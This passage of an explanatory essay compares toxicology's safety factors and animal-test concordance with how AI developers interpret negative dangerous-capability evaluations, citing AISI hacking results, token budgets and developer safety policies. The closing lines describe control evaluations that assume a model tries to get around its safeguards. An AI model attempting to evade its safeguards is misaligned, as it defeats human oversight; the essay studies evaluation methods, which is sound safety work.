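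With 50 animals in each group, five harmed animals are enough for a significant effect. At a dose of 30, the researchers will typically see harm in 10 animals, so the effect at that dose is now significant. At a dose of 10, they will typically see it in two or three, which is too few. The NOAEL falls to 10 about 88% of the time.

| Animals per group | Typical NOAEL | True rate of harm at the NOAEL | Human limit (NOAEL divided by 100) |
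|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 20% | 0.3 |
| 50 | 10 | 5% | 0.1 |

The company with the smaller study may expose people to three times as much of the same chemical. Its "no-effect" dose harms one animal in five. The company saw harm in two of the 10 animals given that dose, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 51%.

Real studies have the same problem, though it usually isn't this bad. More and colleagues report that the estimated effect at the NOAEL averages close to 10% for harms that an animal either has or doesn't have, such as a tumour, and about 5% for measurements such as body weight.

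The NOAEL also can only be one of the doses that researchers chose to test. If the small study had not included the dose of 30, its NOAEL would have been 10, the same as in the large study. If no dose has a significant effect, the highest one becomes the NOAEL. If every dose has an effect, assessors may start from the lowest one, although an even lower dose could cause harm.

### How the benchmark dose removes the reward for a weak study

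In 1984 the statistician Kenny Crump proposed a different starting point, the benchmark dose. Analysts choose a small increase in harm, often 10%. They then fit a curve to the results from all the dose groups and find the dose at which the curve reaches that increase. They also calculate a range of uncertainty around this dose, and regulators use the lower end of the range.

Suppose both studies in the example get results that match the true rates exactly. Analysts fit a Weibull curve, a common choice, with the usual restriction that keeps it from rising extremely steeply at very low doses. Both studies then give a benchmark dose of about 17, but the 95% lower limit is about 8 with 10 animals per group and about 10 with 50. Dividing by 100 gives limits for people of 0.08 and 0.10. The smaller study now leads to a slightly lower limit for people than the larger one, whereas with the NOAEL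 its limit was three times as high. A company that pays for more animals gets a narrower confidence interval and usually a higher limit.

The choice of curve still matters, especially when the data are weak. Without the restriction on the Weibull curve, the small study's lower limit falls from 8 to about 3. To deal with this, EFSA averages over 16 curves in its guidance, and since 2022 it has recommended a Bayesian method, which can include what scientists already knew. If the range is still very wide, More and colleagues warn that the lower limit may not be a suitable basis for a decision.

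A benchmark dose is a dose with a stated effect, so it isn't a safe dose either, and regulators divide it by the same safety factors as a NOAEL. Analysts derive it by fitting a curve to observed harm, so they normally can't get one from a study in which the chemical had no detectable effect at any dose.

### Where the hundredfold factor came from

Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, two scientists at FDA, explained the factor in a short 1954 paper called "100-Fold Margin of Safety". People might be more sensitive than laboratory animals, and some people, such as the sick, might be more sensitive than others. Lehman and Fitzhugh treated the number as a good target rather than an exact measure of safety. Toxicologists now usually explain it as two separate tens:

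Human limit = NOAEL ÷ (10 for species × 10 for human variation)

In 1993 the British toxicologist Andrew Renwick proposed splitting each tenfold safety factor into two smaller factors. One covers differences in how much of the substance reaches the tissue, which depends on how the body absorbs it, breaks it down and gets rid of it. The other covers differences in how strongly the tissue reacts to the amount that reaches it. For differences between species, the two factors are 4 and 2.5. The World Health Organization's chemical safety programme kept those numbers but split the tenfold factor for human variation equally, into two factors of about 3.2.

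The split lets regulators replace one part of the default with a measurement and keep the rest. Suppose researchers find that the same dose per kilogram produces twice as high a blood level in people as in rats. The 4 becomes 2, the species factor becomes 5, and the total drops from 100 to 50. If people's blood levels are eight times as high, the species factor becomes 20 and the total rises to 200. A company therefore has a reason to make the measurement, although it risks a higher total.

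Regulators add further factors when evidence is missing. The EPA may apply a factor of up to ten when the only data come from a dose that caused harm, another when a short study is used to estimate the effects of lifetime exposure, and another when important studies don't exist. For pesticides in food, a 1996 US law requires an extra factor of ten to protect infants and children, unless reliable data support a different one.

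Assessors multiply these factors together, so three more factors of ten on top of the original hundred would give 100,000. In 2002 an EPA review panel recommended a ceiling of 3,000 on the combined factor, and advised against setting a limit at all when four or more areas of uncertainty each needed a full factor of ten. Assessors then know so little that dividing by a larger number doesn't help much.

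### Are the tens more than a convention?

Critics point out that ten is a suspiciously round number. Nobody measured the difference between rats and people for every chemical and found that it was ten, and the choice may well reflect the habit of counting in tens.

The numbers have some support. Small animals generally get rid of a substance faster than large ones, so they can tolerate more of it for their weight. A common rule is that the equivalent dose per kilogram falls with the fourth root of body weight. By that rule, a 70-kilogram person should tolerate about a quarter as much per kilogram as a 250-gram rat, which is close to Renwick's factor of 4, and about a seventh as much as a 30-gram mouse. Ten is therefore a reasonable allowance for an average chemical tested in rats, but it leaves less room for one tested in mice.

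A safety factor of ten protects fewer people when sensitivity to a chemical varies more from person to person. Suppose sensitivity follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about two-thirds of people within a factor of 2.5 of the typical person. If regulators divide the dose that harms a typical person by ten, about 0.6% of people remain at risk. If two-thirds of people are within a factor of 4, about 5% remain at risk, or eight times as many.

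Some toxicologists think the combined hundredfold factor is too cautious, because a chemical is unlikely to be the worst case for both differences between species and variation among people. Others think it isn't cautious enough. Olwenn Martin and colleagues argued in 2013 that it leaves no reliable reserve for the combined effects of many chemicals. A wide margin can also fail completely if people react in a way the test animals don't, as in the 2006 trial of the antibody TGN1412.

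The tenfold safety factors are best seen as defaults that people agreed on in advance and later found to be roughly the right size. Agreeing in advance has some value of its own, because it stops a company from negotiating a smaller factor for each new product. AI developers could agree on a default too, but they don't yet have decades of measurements to check it against.

### What would count as a dose for an AI model?

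Using a safety factor requires a dose to divide. According to More and colleagues, the benchmark dose method could work outside toxicology if the response keeps moving in one direction as the dose rises (a monotone response) and analysts can define the effect as a change from a background level. Several features of an AI test could serve as the dose.

| Possible dose | How to measure it | Does success rise with it? |
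|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Number of independent tries | Yes, if the user can recognise a success |
| Computing budget | Tokens per attempt | Usually, until it levels off |
| Tools | No natural scale | Usually, though a poor tool can get in the way |
| User skill | Training or experience | Not necessarily |
| Training compute | Calculations used in training, adjusted for better methods | On average, but not on every task |

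The easiest dose to measure is the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a test that allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times more than typical benchmarks allow. When a model ran short of working memory, it replaced the earlier part of its work with a summary and carried on. It could also submit up to 999 answers, unless it kept submitting nearly the same one. This dose is more realistic for hacking than for biology, where users can't easily recognise a correct answer.

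User skill is harder to use as a dose, because the people who gain the most from a model could be those with intermediate skill. A complete beginner may not understand the model's advice, and an expert may not need it. Evaluators who tested only these two groups could wrongly conclude that the model makes little difference.

A developer that trains a new model with four times as much compute gets a different model with different abilities, so training compute isn't a dose. The closest comparison in toxicology is predicting the effect of a new chemical from a related one.

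The doses also don't simply add up. Taking one aspirin a day for 100 days is very different from taking 100 aspirins at once. Similarly, ten attempts with 10 million tokens each may all fail at a long task that one attempt with 100 million tokens would complete.

A bigger difference is who controls the dose. A regulator who sets a limit for aspartame can check how much of it companies put in drinks. An AI developer can limit a customer's use of its model or close the account, but it can't limit the budget of someone who has stolen the weights or downloaded them legally. Dividing a safe budget by 100 is then pointless, because that person won't keep to the resulting limit.

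Developers can still use a margin by reversing the calculation. They estimate the largest budget an attacker is likely to have and test the model with several times as much. If the model still fails, that multiple is the margin. A large margin can be expensive. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts the average cost of a hacking attempt with up to 50 million tokens at around $10. An attacker with $10,000 could afford about 1,000 attempts at a task. Evaluators who wanted a hundredfold margin over that attacker would have to spend about $1 million on that task alone.

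### How success rises with the budget

In hacking tests that AISI ran with the security company Irregular, the success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a developer that stopped at 10 million would have recorded negative results on them.

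AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If its success rate rises by the same amount with each doubling of tokens, it gains about 5.4 percentage points per doubling and reaches 10% at about 3.8 million tokens. That token count is the equivalent of a benchmark dose. Evaluators could report its lower confidence limit, so that a test with few attempts would produce a lower, more cautious figure. They couldn't safely extend the same line to a billion tokens, because the curve has to level off somewhere.

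AISI also built a larger test called "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to its *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Newer models get further with the same token budget. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit, so the test didn't show its best performance.

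*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the newer version's favour about 18% of the time. But the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulated attack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Developers therefore can't assume that a negative result for one version of a model applies to the next, even if both have the same name.

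Before Mythos Preview, someone could have called 100 million tokens the "no-observed-success" budget for this attack. That label would have had the same weakness as a NOAEL, because AISI ran several of the older models only five times at the full budget. Five failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 45%, and Claude Opus 4.6's ten failures are compatible with a rate as high as 26%.

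Counting completed steps is more informative than measuring the success rate. A model that averages 16 steps is closer to completing the attack than one that averages four, even though both have a success rate of zero. Evaluators can also fit a curve to the step counts when no model has completed the whole attack, whereas toxicologists have no curve to fit when no animal shows any harm.

These results don't show how models would perform against a well-defended company, because AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. Larger token budgets also don't help on every task. On a set of health questions, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program it has written.

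### What margins have developers used?

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) propose using a margin to show that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. The developer trains the model on examples of proxy tasks, which stand in for a real attack, and checks that it still fails at them. The developer also has to argue that its experts are good enough at finding attacks, and that the model will remain incapable while it is in use.

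The experts will inevitably miss something, such as better software for running the model. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to show that the model is far from dangerous. Testers can show this with easier versions of a task. A model that can't carry out an attack even with substantial help is further from danger than one that fails only the hardest version. Clymer and colleagues give GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, as an example of a model that is far from dangerous.

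The idea is sensible, but Clymer and colleagues don't say how large the margin should be. Difficulty also has no natural unit. A task might be made easier by halving its length or by requiring only one of two skills, but the developer can't infer from either change how many months of progress separate the model from the full task.

Under an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic made a preliminary assessment of a model and then, if necessary, a comprehensive one. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on LessWrong, reports that the 2024 version triggered the comprehensive assessment when either six months had passed since the last one or effective compute had grown more than fourfold. Effective compute is the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. The post criticizes Anthropic for promising only to check these triggers "routinely"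 rather than promising a full assessment at least every six months.

Anthropic's fourfold trigger set how often to test, so it was not a safety factor in the toxicologist's sense. It protected people only if a model that passed one assessment couldn't become dangerous before effective compute had quadrupled. To know that, Anthropic would have needed to measure how quickly dangerous abilities grow with compute.

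Anthropic also relied on its models' distance from its thresholds to make up for weak testing. An Anthropic employee, commenting on the LessWrong post, acknowledged "significant under-elicitation" but said the thresholds were far enough away that even better elicitation was unlikely to take the models past them. This is a legitimate use of a margin, and it works as long as the developer can estimate how much ability its tests missed. That amount can be large, since better software raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on the buffer overflow tests fourteenfold.

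Anthropic has since replaced the policy that contained the fourfold trigger, and it describes the February 2026 version as a comprehensive rewrite. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 defines capability thresholds in words and doesn't tie them to a multiple of compute. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It now publishes Risk Reports, which explain its overall view of the danger, and recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the greater transparency but notes that the new documents still rely largely on self-reporting.

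Google still uses a margin. In the first version of its framework, published in 2024, Google DeepMind promised "early warning evaluations" that would leave an adequate safety buffer between one round of tests and the next. Version 2.0 added a specific alert threshold. Both remain in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. The alert threshold is meant to warn Google if a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or change the threshold.

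Google may also change the threshold after a model has reached it, if the company judges that the model is still far from the dangerous level and the risk is acceptable. Toxicologists do something similar when they replace a default factor with a measured one, but they have to produce the measurement first. The framework doesn't give the size of the buffer, so outsiders can't tell whether a new threshold reflects better evidence or merely allows the next model to pass.

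Other companies promise less. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared the policies of 12 developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies addressed when or how often to run evaluations, and seven addressed how to bring out a model's full abilities. A developer whose policy covers neither could treat a single weak test as valid indefinitely.

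### How long does a fourfold margin last?

A margin in ability turns into a period of time once evaluators know how fast ability grows:

Lifetime of the margin = doubling time × log₂(margin)

AISI measures a model's hacking ability by the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, where length is how long a task would take a human expert. Suppose a developer's best model can handle two-hour tasks, and the developer considers eight hours dangerous. The margin is fourfold, or two doublings. If the task length the developer's best model can handle doubles every four months, the margin lasts eight months.

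In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. For METR's software tasks, AISI calculates a doubling time of about four months.

| Margin | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 16 months | 9 months | 8 months |
| 10-fold | 27 months | 16 months | 13 months |
| 100-fold | 53 months | 31 months | 27 months |

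Someone who set a fourfold margin in November 2025 would have expected it to last until early 2027. Three months later, the new estimate would have changed that to about August 2026. Even the toxicologist's hundredfold factor would last only just over two years at the fastest rate in the table.

These doubling times describe the best models available at each date, so they apply to a developer's next model. A released model doesn't double its ability every four months, but its margin shrinks when people find better ways to use it or can afford to run it for longer.

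A larger token budget can use up a fourfold margin immediately. AISI's doubling times come from tests with a low budget of 2.5 million tokens, which makes it easier to compare models from different years. When AISI raised the budget to 50 million tokens, its estimate for the best models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. With a similar increase, the model of the developer with a two-hour result and an eight-hour threshold would already have passed the threshold, so the developer would not have had eight months of safety.

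Progress also looks faster at the higher token budget. For models from the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If a trend that doubled every four months became 60% steeper, it would double every two and a half months, and a fourfold margin would last five months instead of eight.

Effective compute doesn't avoid this problem. Anthropic's current policy gives a ninefold increase in effective compute as an example of a normal year of progress, and an 81-fold increase as an example of a year at double the usual pace. In the normal year, effective compute would take seven and a half months to quadruple, so the old six-month limit would have triggered an assessment first. At double the pace, it would quadruple in less than four months, so the fourfold trigger would come first. At that pace, a developer that tested only every six months would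 run its next assessment after a ninefold increase.

### What a justified factor would need

To set a no-effect level, developers would need a measure of dose for which a higher dose reliably means more success. The token budget is the best candidate, at least for hacking. AISI's curves show the share of attempts that have succeeded by a given budget, so they can never fall as the budget grows. This measure suits an attacker who can stop as soon as something works. Success rises less reliably from one model to the next, as newer models do worse than their predecessors on about 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test. A safety factor based on average ability could therefore miss a new model that is unusually good at one dangerous task.

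The factor should also come from measured variation. Like Renwick, developers could split it into parts and replace each part when they have data. One part would cover the difference between the test and a determined user. Using AISI's estimates for the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens calls for a factor of 7. Another part would cover progress until the next test. With a doubling time of four months and a test every six months, that factor is about 2.8. Together they come to about 20:

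7 × 2.8 ≈ 20

With a threshold of eight hours, a developer that ran only the cheaper test would have to retest or add safeguards once a model could handle tasks of 24 minutes. If it ran the 50-million-token test, it could drop the factor of 7, and the limit would rise to almost three hours. Larger animal studies usually raise the limit for a chemical in the same way.

The factor of 7 is only a first guess, because it comes from one set of hacking tasks and a few models. The right factor for extra tokens would be close to 1 on AISI's health questions, but it could be far more than 7 on a task where the model needs a long time to find and fix its mistakes. Several independent teams could test the same models and measure how much their results differ. Once they have tested enough models, developers could choose a factor that covers 95% of the differences, and add another factor for dangers nobody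 has measured yet.

Every result would also need an expiry date. Clymer and colleagues suggest approving a model for a fixed period and reassessing it before any extension. The developer should retest sooner if the model changes or if someone finds a much better way to use it. An expiry date works only if the developer can still withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the margin has to last as long as anyone might use the model, and no multiple in the table above is large enough for that.

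A safety factor also requires a measurable gap between what a model can do and what would be dangerous. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's hacking tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, even with the low token budget. The longest task in the set takes 12 hours, so the test can't show how far beyond that the model's ability extends. Its developer also can't claim any margin for attacks on small, undefended networks, because the model has already carried them out in simulation. Clymer and colleagues expected this kind of argument to stop working, since a model that could automate half of all intellectual work would probably have some dangerous abilities. The developer then has to show that its safeguards will keep people from using those abilities.

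## How well do negative results in animals and benchmarks predict the real world?

A safety factor helps only if the test responds to the same thing that causes harm outside the laboratory. If rats don't react to a drug as people do, or a quiz tests few of the skills needed to build a weapon, a product can pass by a wide margin and still be dangerous. Toxicologists can check this, because companies test many drugs in animals and then in people. Several groups have compared the results and disagree sharply about how well a clean animal study predicts safety in people.

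### Comparing animals with people

*Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals* (Olson, Betton and colleagues, 2000) collected cases from 12 drug companies. Each company listed drugs whose harm in human trials was serious enough to end development, limit the dose, require monitoring of drug levels or restrict who could take the drug. Company staff then looked back at the animal studies and judged whether the drug had affected the same organ. The final set covered 150 drugs and 221 harms.

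Animal tests had shown a matching harm in 71% of the cases. Tests in non-rodents, mainly dogs, matched 63%, and tests in rodents, mainly rats, matched 43%. If the two groups of tests had missed harms independently, together they would have caught about 79%. They caught fewer because they tend to miss the same harms, just as similar biology quizzes tend to fail to flag the same models. Animal tests were best at predicting harm to the blood, gut and heart, and worst at predicting harm to the skin. They had predicted 75% of the harms that first appeared in phase 1 trials but only 52% of those that first appeared in phase 3.

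*Current nonclinical testing paradigm enables safe entry to First-In-Human clinical trials* (Monticello, Jones and colleagues, 2017) uses pooled data on 182 molecules to compare animal studies with phase 1 trials, organ system by organ system. Animals had shown 48% of the harms that people later had. Where people had no harm, the animals had shown none 84% of the time. Monticello and colleagues emphasise the negative predictive value of 86%, which is the share of animal results showing no toxicity that were followed by human results showing none. They conclude that an absence of toxicity in animals strongly predicts the same in people.

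Bailey, Thew and Balls (2014), in *An Analysis of the Use of Animal Models in Predicting Human Toxicology*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They argued that an animal study that finds no toxicity lends "little or virtually no evidential weight" to the idea that a drug will be harmless to people. They used a commercial database of 2,366 drugs, which lists hundreds of specific effects in people and animals, to calculate likelihood ratios for rats, mice and rabbits, as they had already done for dogs.

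### Why the studies seem to disagree

Olson and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't work out how often animal tests raise false alarms, because they included only drugs that had harmed people. A test that flagged 71% of all drugs, whether harmful or not, would have matched just as many harms without helping to distinguish harmful drugs from safe ones.

Cancer testing shows a similar pattern. *Animal to human translation* (Leenaars, Kouwenaar et al., 2019) describes a comparison of 287 drugs that companies had tested for cancer in rodents. The rodent studies detected 73% of the drugs that cause cancer in people, about the same share as in Olson's survey. But 161 of the 287 drugs tested positive, and only about 20% of those were human carcinogens. These figures imply false alarms for roughly half of the drugs that don't cause cancer in people. The likelihood ratio of a negative result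 is therefore about 0.58, compared with 0.27 if there had been no false alarms.

The 86% from Monticello and colleagues has a different problem. Their percentages imply that people had a harm in about 20% of the comparisons. Out of 1,000 comparisons, that gives:

- 200 with a harm in people, of which the animals showed 96 and missed 104
- 800 with no harm in people, of which the animals cleared 672 and wrongly flagged 128

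The animal tests therefore gave 776 negative results, of which 672, or about 87%, were correct (the difference from 86% is due to rounding). But declaring every drug harmless without any animal tests would have been correct 80% of the time. If only 2% of the comparisons had involved a harm, the same tests would have had a negative predictive value of almost 99%, despite being no better at detecting harm.

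Monticello and colleagues acknowledge that the high value is "largely based on the low clinical positive prevalence" in their database (quoted in Bailey and Balls, 2019, *Recent efforts to elucidate the scientific validity of animal-based drug tests*). Harm was rare partly because companies had already screened out many bad compounds by other means.

The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on how common harm is, so it allows a fairer comparison. Bailey and colleagues report its inverse, so higher numbers mean better tests. The table converts their figures to the usual form, in which lower numbers mean better tests.

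| Comparison | Likelihood ratio of a clean animal result | Chance of harm afterwards, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Monticello and colleagues, all species | 0.62 | 13% |
| Bailey and colleagues, rats | 0.55 | 12% |
| Bailey and colleagues, mice | 0.72 | 15% |
| Bailey and colleagues, rabbits | 0.89 | 18% |
| Bailey and colleagues, dogs | 0.91 | 19% |
| Rodent cancer studies | 0.58 | 13% |

For rats, the animal-testing critics' figure is slightly more favourable than the drug industry's overall figure. The two groups mostly disagree about how to describe a ratio of around 0.6. A negative result with that ratio cuts the odds of harm by about 40%, which is useful but much weaker evidence than a negative from the 90% test in the first worked example, whose ratio was 0.11. Both groups also have an interest in the answer, since Monticello and colleagues worked largely for drug companies and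 Bailey and Thew worked for the British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection.

Bailey and colleagues' figures are medians over many effects. A clean rat study changed the odds by only 2% for some effects and cut them a hundredfold for others. Animals can't reveal some harms at all. Liu and Fan (2026), in *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans*, found that psychiatric disorders made up 5.4% of the recorded effects of conventional drugs in people and less than 1% of those in animals. They also warn that the number of true negatives in such databases is an estimate, because nobody looked for every effect of every drug.

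### The drugs that never reached people

All of these comparisons leave out drugs that companies dropped because of bad animal results. This can make a clean result look less informative than it is.

Suppose 300 out of 1,000 drugs would harm people. Animal tests flag 210 of them, along with 140 of the 700 harmless drugs, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result is 0.30/0.80, or about 0.38. Now suppose companies drop 80% of the flagged drugs, and researchers compare animal and human results for the rest. They will find that the tests flagged 42 harmful drugs and missed 90, and that they flagged 28 harmless drugs and cleared 560. The researchers will calculate a ratio of 0.72 from these numbers, which makes a fairly good test look poor.

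Nobody knows how large this effect is. Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Six decades of evidence*, point out that the human outcomes of dropped drugs remain unknown, so companies can't assume that the animal results were right. Several of them belong to groups that oppose animal testing, but the argument is sound. If most of the dropped drugs would have been harmless to people, the true ratio could be close to the measured one.

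### Thalidomide

Averages don't show why a particular test fails. In the late 1950s the German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Over 10,000 children were born with severe malformations, most often of the arms.

Vargesson (2015) writes in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* that people still dispute exactly which tests Grünenthal ran on thalidomide before selling it. The usual account is that nobody tested it for harm to the fetus in a susceptible species, but the company says it met the standards of the time. A clean result in mice would have meant little, because mice are less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits and monkeys are. The drug also damages a human embryo only between about day 20 and day 36 after fertilisation, so a study that gave it to animals outside the matching period could easily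 find no harm.

Regulators responded by requiring tests aimed at this kind of harm. According to *Inclusion of women susceptible to and becoming pregnant in preregistration clinical trials*, international guidelines now cover which species to test and how many, and call for studies of fertility, the embryo and fetus, and the period around and after birth. Vargesson adds that companies now screen drugs in several species and in laboratory tests without live animals.

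An AI developer makes a similar mistake if it tests a model on general chemistry and assumes the result applies to every use of chemistry. A model that is no help to a student with an exam may still greatly help someone with a laboratory and one specific problem.

### Fialuridine

In 1993, fifteen patients began a six-month trial of fialuridine, an experimental drug for hepatitis B. *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice* (Peltz and Glenn) reports that the first eight weeks looked promising, with few side effects. By week 13, the researchers had to stop the trial. Seven patients developed liver failure. Five died, and the other two survived only because they received liver transplants.

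*Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models* reports that researchers had earlier found no liver damage in mice, rats, dogs or monkeys at up to 1,000 times the human dose. Attarwala (2010), in *TGN1412*, gives the figure as 100 times. *The utility of a differentiated preclinical liver model, HepaRG cells* adds that four earlier human trials had also found no toxicity, but they were much shorter.

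Fialuridine damages mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Human mitochondria may have a transporter that lets the drug in, while mouse mitochondria lack it, which would explain why even very large doses didn't harm the mice. The length of the studies also mattered. Researchers later gave fialuridine to woodchucks infected with hepatitis B, and from the twelfth week the animals lost weight and showed mitochondrial injury. According to Attarwala, researchers had also tested woodchucks before the human trials, but not for long enough to see this.

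Olson and colleagues found that when animals revealed a human harm, 94% of the time it first appeared in them within a month. This doesn't show that longer studies are a waste of money, because the figure excludes harms that animals did not reveal, which would include one like fialuridine's.

The FDA now recommends that companies check antiretroviral drugs for mitochondrial damage before human trials. Researchers have also built better tests. Peltz and Glenn describe mice with human liver cells in which fialuridine does cause liver failure, so the drug now serves as a positive control.

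AI evaluators face the same problem with systems that work for long periods. If an AI agent only starts to cause trouble after a week of work, that trouble won't appear in any of a thousand one-hour tests.

### TGN1412

TGN1412 was an antibody that activated T cells, a type of immune cell. Its developer, TeGenero, hoped it would treat autoimmune disease and leukaemia. The researchers recognised no adverse effects in monkeys given 50 milligrams per kilogram. The first human volunteers received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth of that dose. This margin was five times the usual hundredfold factor.

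On 13 March 2006, six healthy men received the antibody at about the same time. *Cancer immunotherapy trials* reports that all six developed a cytokine storm, an uncontrolled release of the molecules immune cells use as signals. They were in intensive care within 16 hours, and all survived.

TeGenero had reason to trust the monkey tests, because the antibody attached to the monkey version of its target, a receptor called CD28, about as strongly as to the human version. *Beyond Body Weight*, a 2026 review, attributes the disaster to the fact that different T cells carry the receptor in humans and monkeys. Certain human memory T cells responded in a way that the monkeys' cells didn't. *Living in LALA land?* adds that scientists probably underestimated the role of the antibody's stem (the Fc region), which also has to attach to something before the cells are fully activated.

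Even a wide margin gives little protection against a reaction that the monkeys didn't have. But the monkeys had shown a warning sign, a moderate rise in some signalling molecules, and TeGenero's own briefing document for the trial had mentioned the risk of a cytokine storm. Researchers could still call 50 milligrams a no-effect level because they didn't count the rise as adverse.

The European Medicines Agency then revised its rules for risky antibodies and similar drugs. Developers now start from the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the lowest dose they expect to have any effect in a person. They estimate it partly from experiments on human tissue. They also give the drug to one volunteer first and wait before dosing the others (sentinel dosing). In the TGN1412 trial, the last volunteer received his infusion after the first had already fallen ill.

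A developer that releases an AI model to a few users first is doing something similar. This works for harms that appear quickly, but it would not have helped much with fialuridine, which seemed safe for two months.

### Read-across from one chemical or model to another

Toxicologists can't test every chemical in animals, so they often infer the properties of an untested chemical from a similar one that has been tested, a method called read-across. Suppose two chemicals differ by a few atoms and the body breaks both down into the same products. If one causes no tumours in rats, a company may argue that the other won't either. The company has to show that the difference doesn't matter for the harm in question, since a small change in structure can sometimes change toxicity a great deal.

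*Moving forward in carcinogenicity assessment* (Corvi, Madia and colleagues, 2017) reports that companies have used read-across, which predicts a chemical's toxicity from data on similar chemicals, in several European applications for biocides, products that kill pests and microbes. European rules for veterinary drug residues in food also consider similarity, but a company can skip the animal cancer study only if tests for genetic damage are clearly negative, the molecule has no structural features linked to cancer, and people's exposure is negligible.

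TGN1412 shows how read-across can go wrong. According to Attarwala, researchers ran some of the safety studies with related antibodies rather than TGN1412 itself, including a variant called TGN1112. The variant belonged to a different antibody subclass, and subclasses differ mainly in the stem. If the stem contributed to the cytokine storm, tests on TGN1112 could have missed that effect.

Companies and regulators can also read across from a harmful chemical to similar ones. Fialuridine damaged patients' mitochondria, which gave FDA a reason to suspect other antiviral drugs of doing the same. An inference of safety needs better evidence than a suspicion of harm, because wrongly inferring safety leads people to take a harmful drug, while wrongly suspecting harm leads a company to run an unnecessary test.

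AI developers use read-across when they test an early checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) and apply the result to the finished model. They also use it when they argue that a new model is no more capable than one they have already cleared, as in the relative assessments the Frontier Model Forum describes.

The inference adds a second way to be wrong. Suppose a negative result on the checkpoint leaves a 2.6% chance that it has a dangerous capability. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that later training adds the capability if the checkpoint lacks it. The chance that the finished model is dangerous is

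0.026 + 0.974 × 0.10 ≈ 12%

Most of the remaining risk now comes from the later training, so testing the checkpoint more thoroughly would barely reduce it. The 10% figure is invented, but the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed an attack that the earlier version had not.

Developers could reduce this risk by running a small part of the evaluation on both the checkpoint and the finished model. If the finished model scores clearly higher, they would repeat the whole evaluation. If the scores are about the same, the checkpoint's original result is more credible, provided that the small test includes the hardest tasks. Two versions can score the same on easy tasks and differ greatly on hard ones.

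### What low quiz scores showed

For several years AI developers treated low test scores as evidence that their models were safe, because a model that can't pass a biology quiz probably can't help much with a biological weapon. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, written when OpenAI's o1 was new, quotes Lawrence Chan of METR as saying that developers relied on low scores implicitly.

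The reasoning was fairly good, and STREAM's rule-out thresholds rely on the same logic. Suppose 98% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones pass the quiz. Failing it then has a likelihood ratio of 0.02/0.70, or about 0.03, which lowers a 20% chance that the model is dangerous to 0.7%. No animal study in the table above comes close to that. However, the quiz figures are hypothetical and assume that the model tried to pass.

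Then models began to pass. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer by searching the web, came out in 2023, and models reached human level within a year. LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, came out in July 2024. By September, o1-preview could correct 75% of the faulty laboratory instructions in one part of it, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access. Many older benchmarks are now saturated, meaning that models score close to the maximum.

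| Share of harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.7% | 45% |
| 95% | 9% | 21% |

Once nearly all models pass the quiz, passing barely changes the estimated chance that a model is dangerous from its starting value of 20%. Failing is also weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, because a modern model that fails an easy quiz may have refused to answer or run into a software fault. When a quiz is saturated, the developer loses a reason to call the model safe, but the result doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because growing a virus also takes practical skills that the quiz doesn't test.

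Transformer also quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicting that arguments from inability would fail within a year. The AISI results show that they have since failed for some kinds of hacking. Developers can write harder tests, but failing a harder test is weaker evidence that the model is safe, because a model that can't complete a 32-step attack may still be able to complete a 10-step one that does serious damage.

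The alternative is to test the safeguards. In a control evaluation, for example, researchers assume that the model is trying to get around its safeguards and check whether it could succeed. But if they find no way around them, they have another negative result to interpret.

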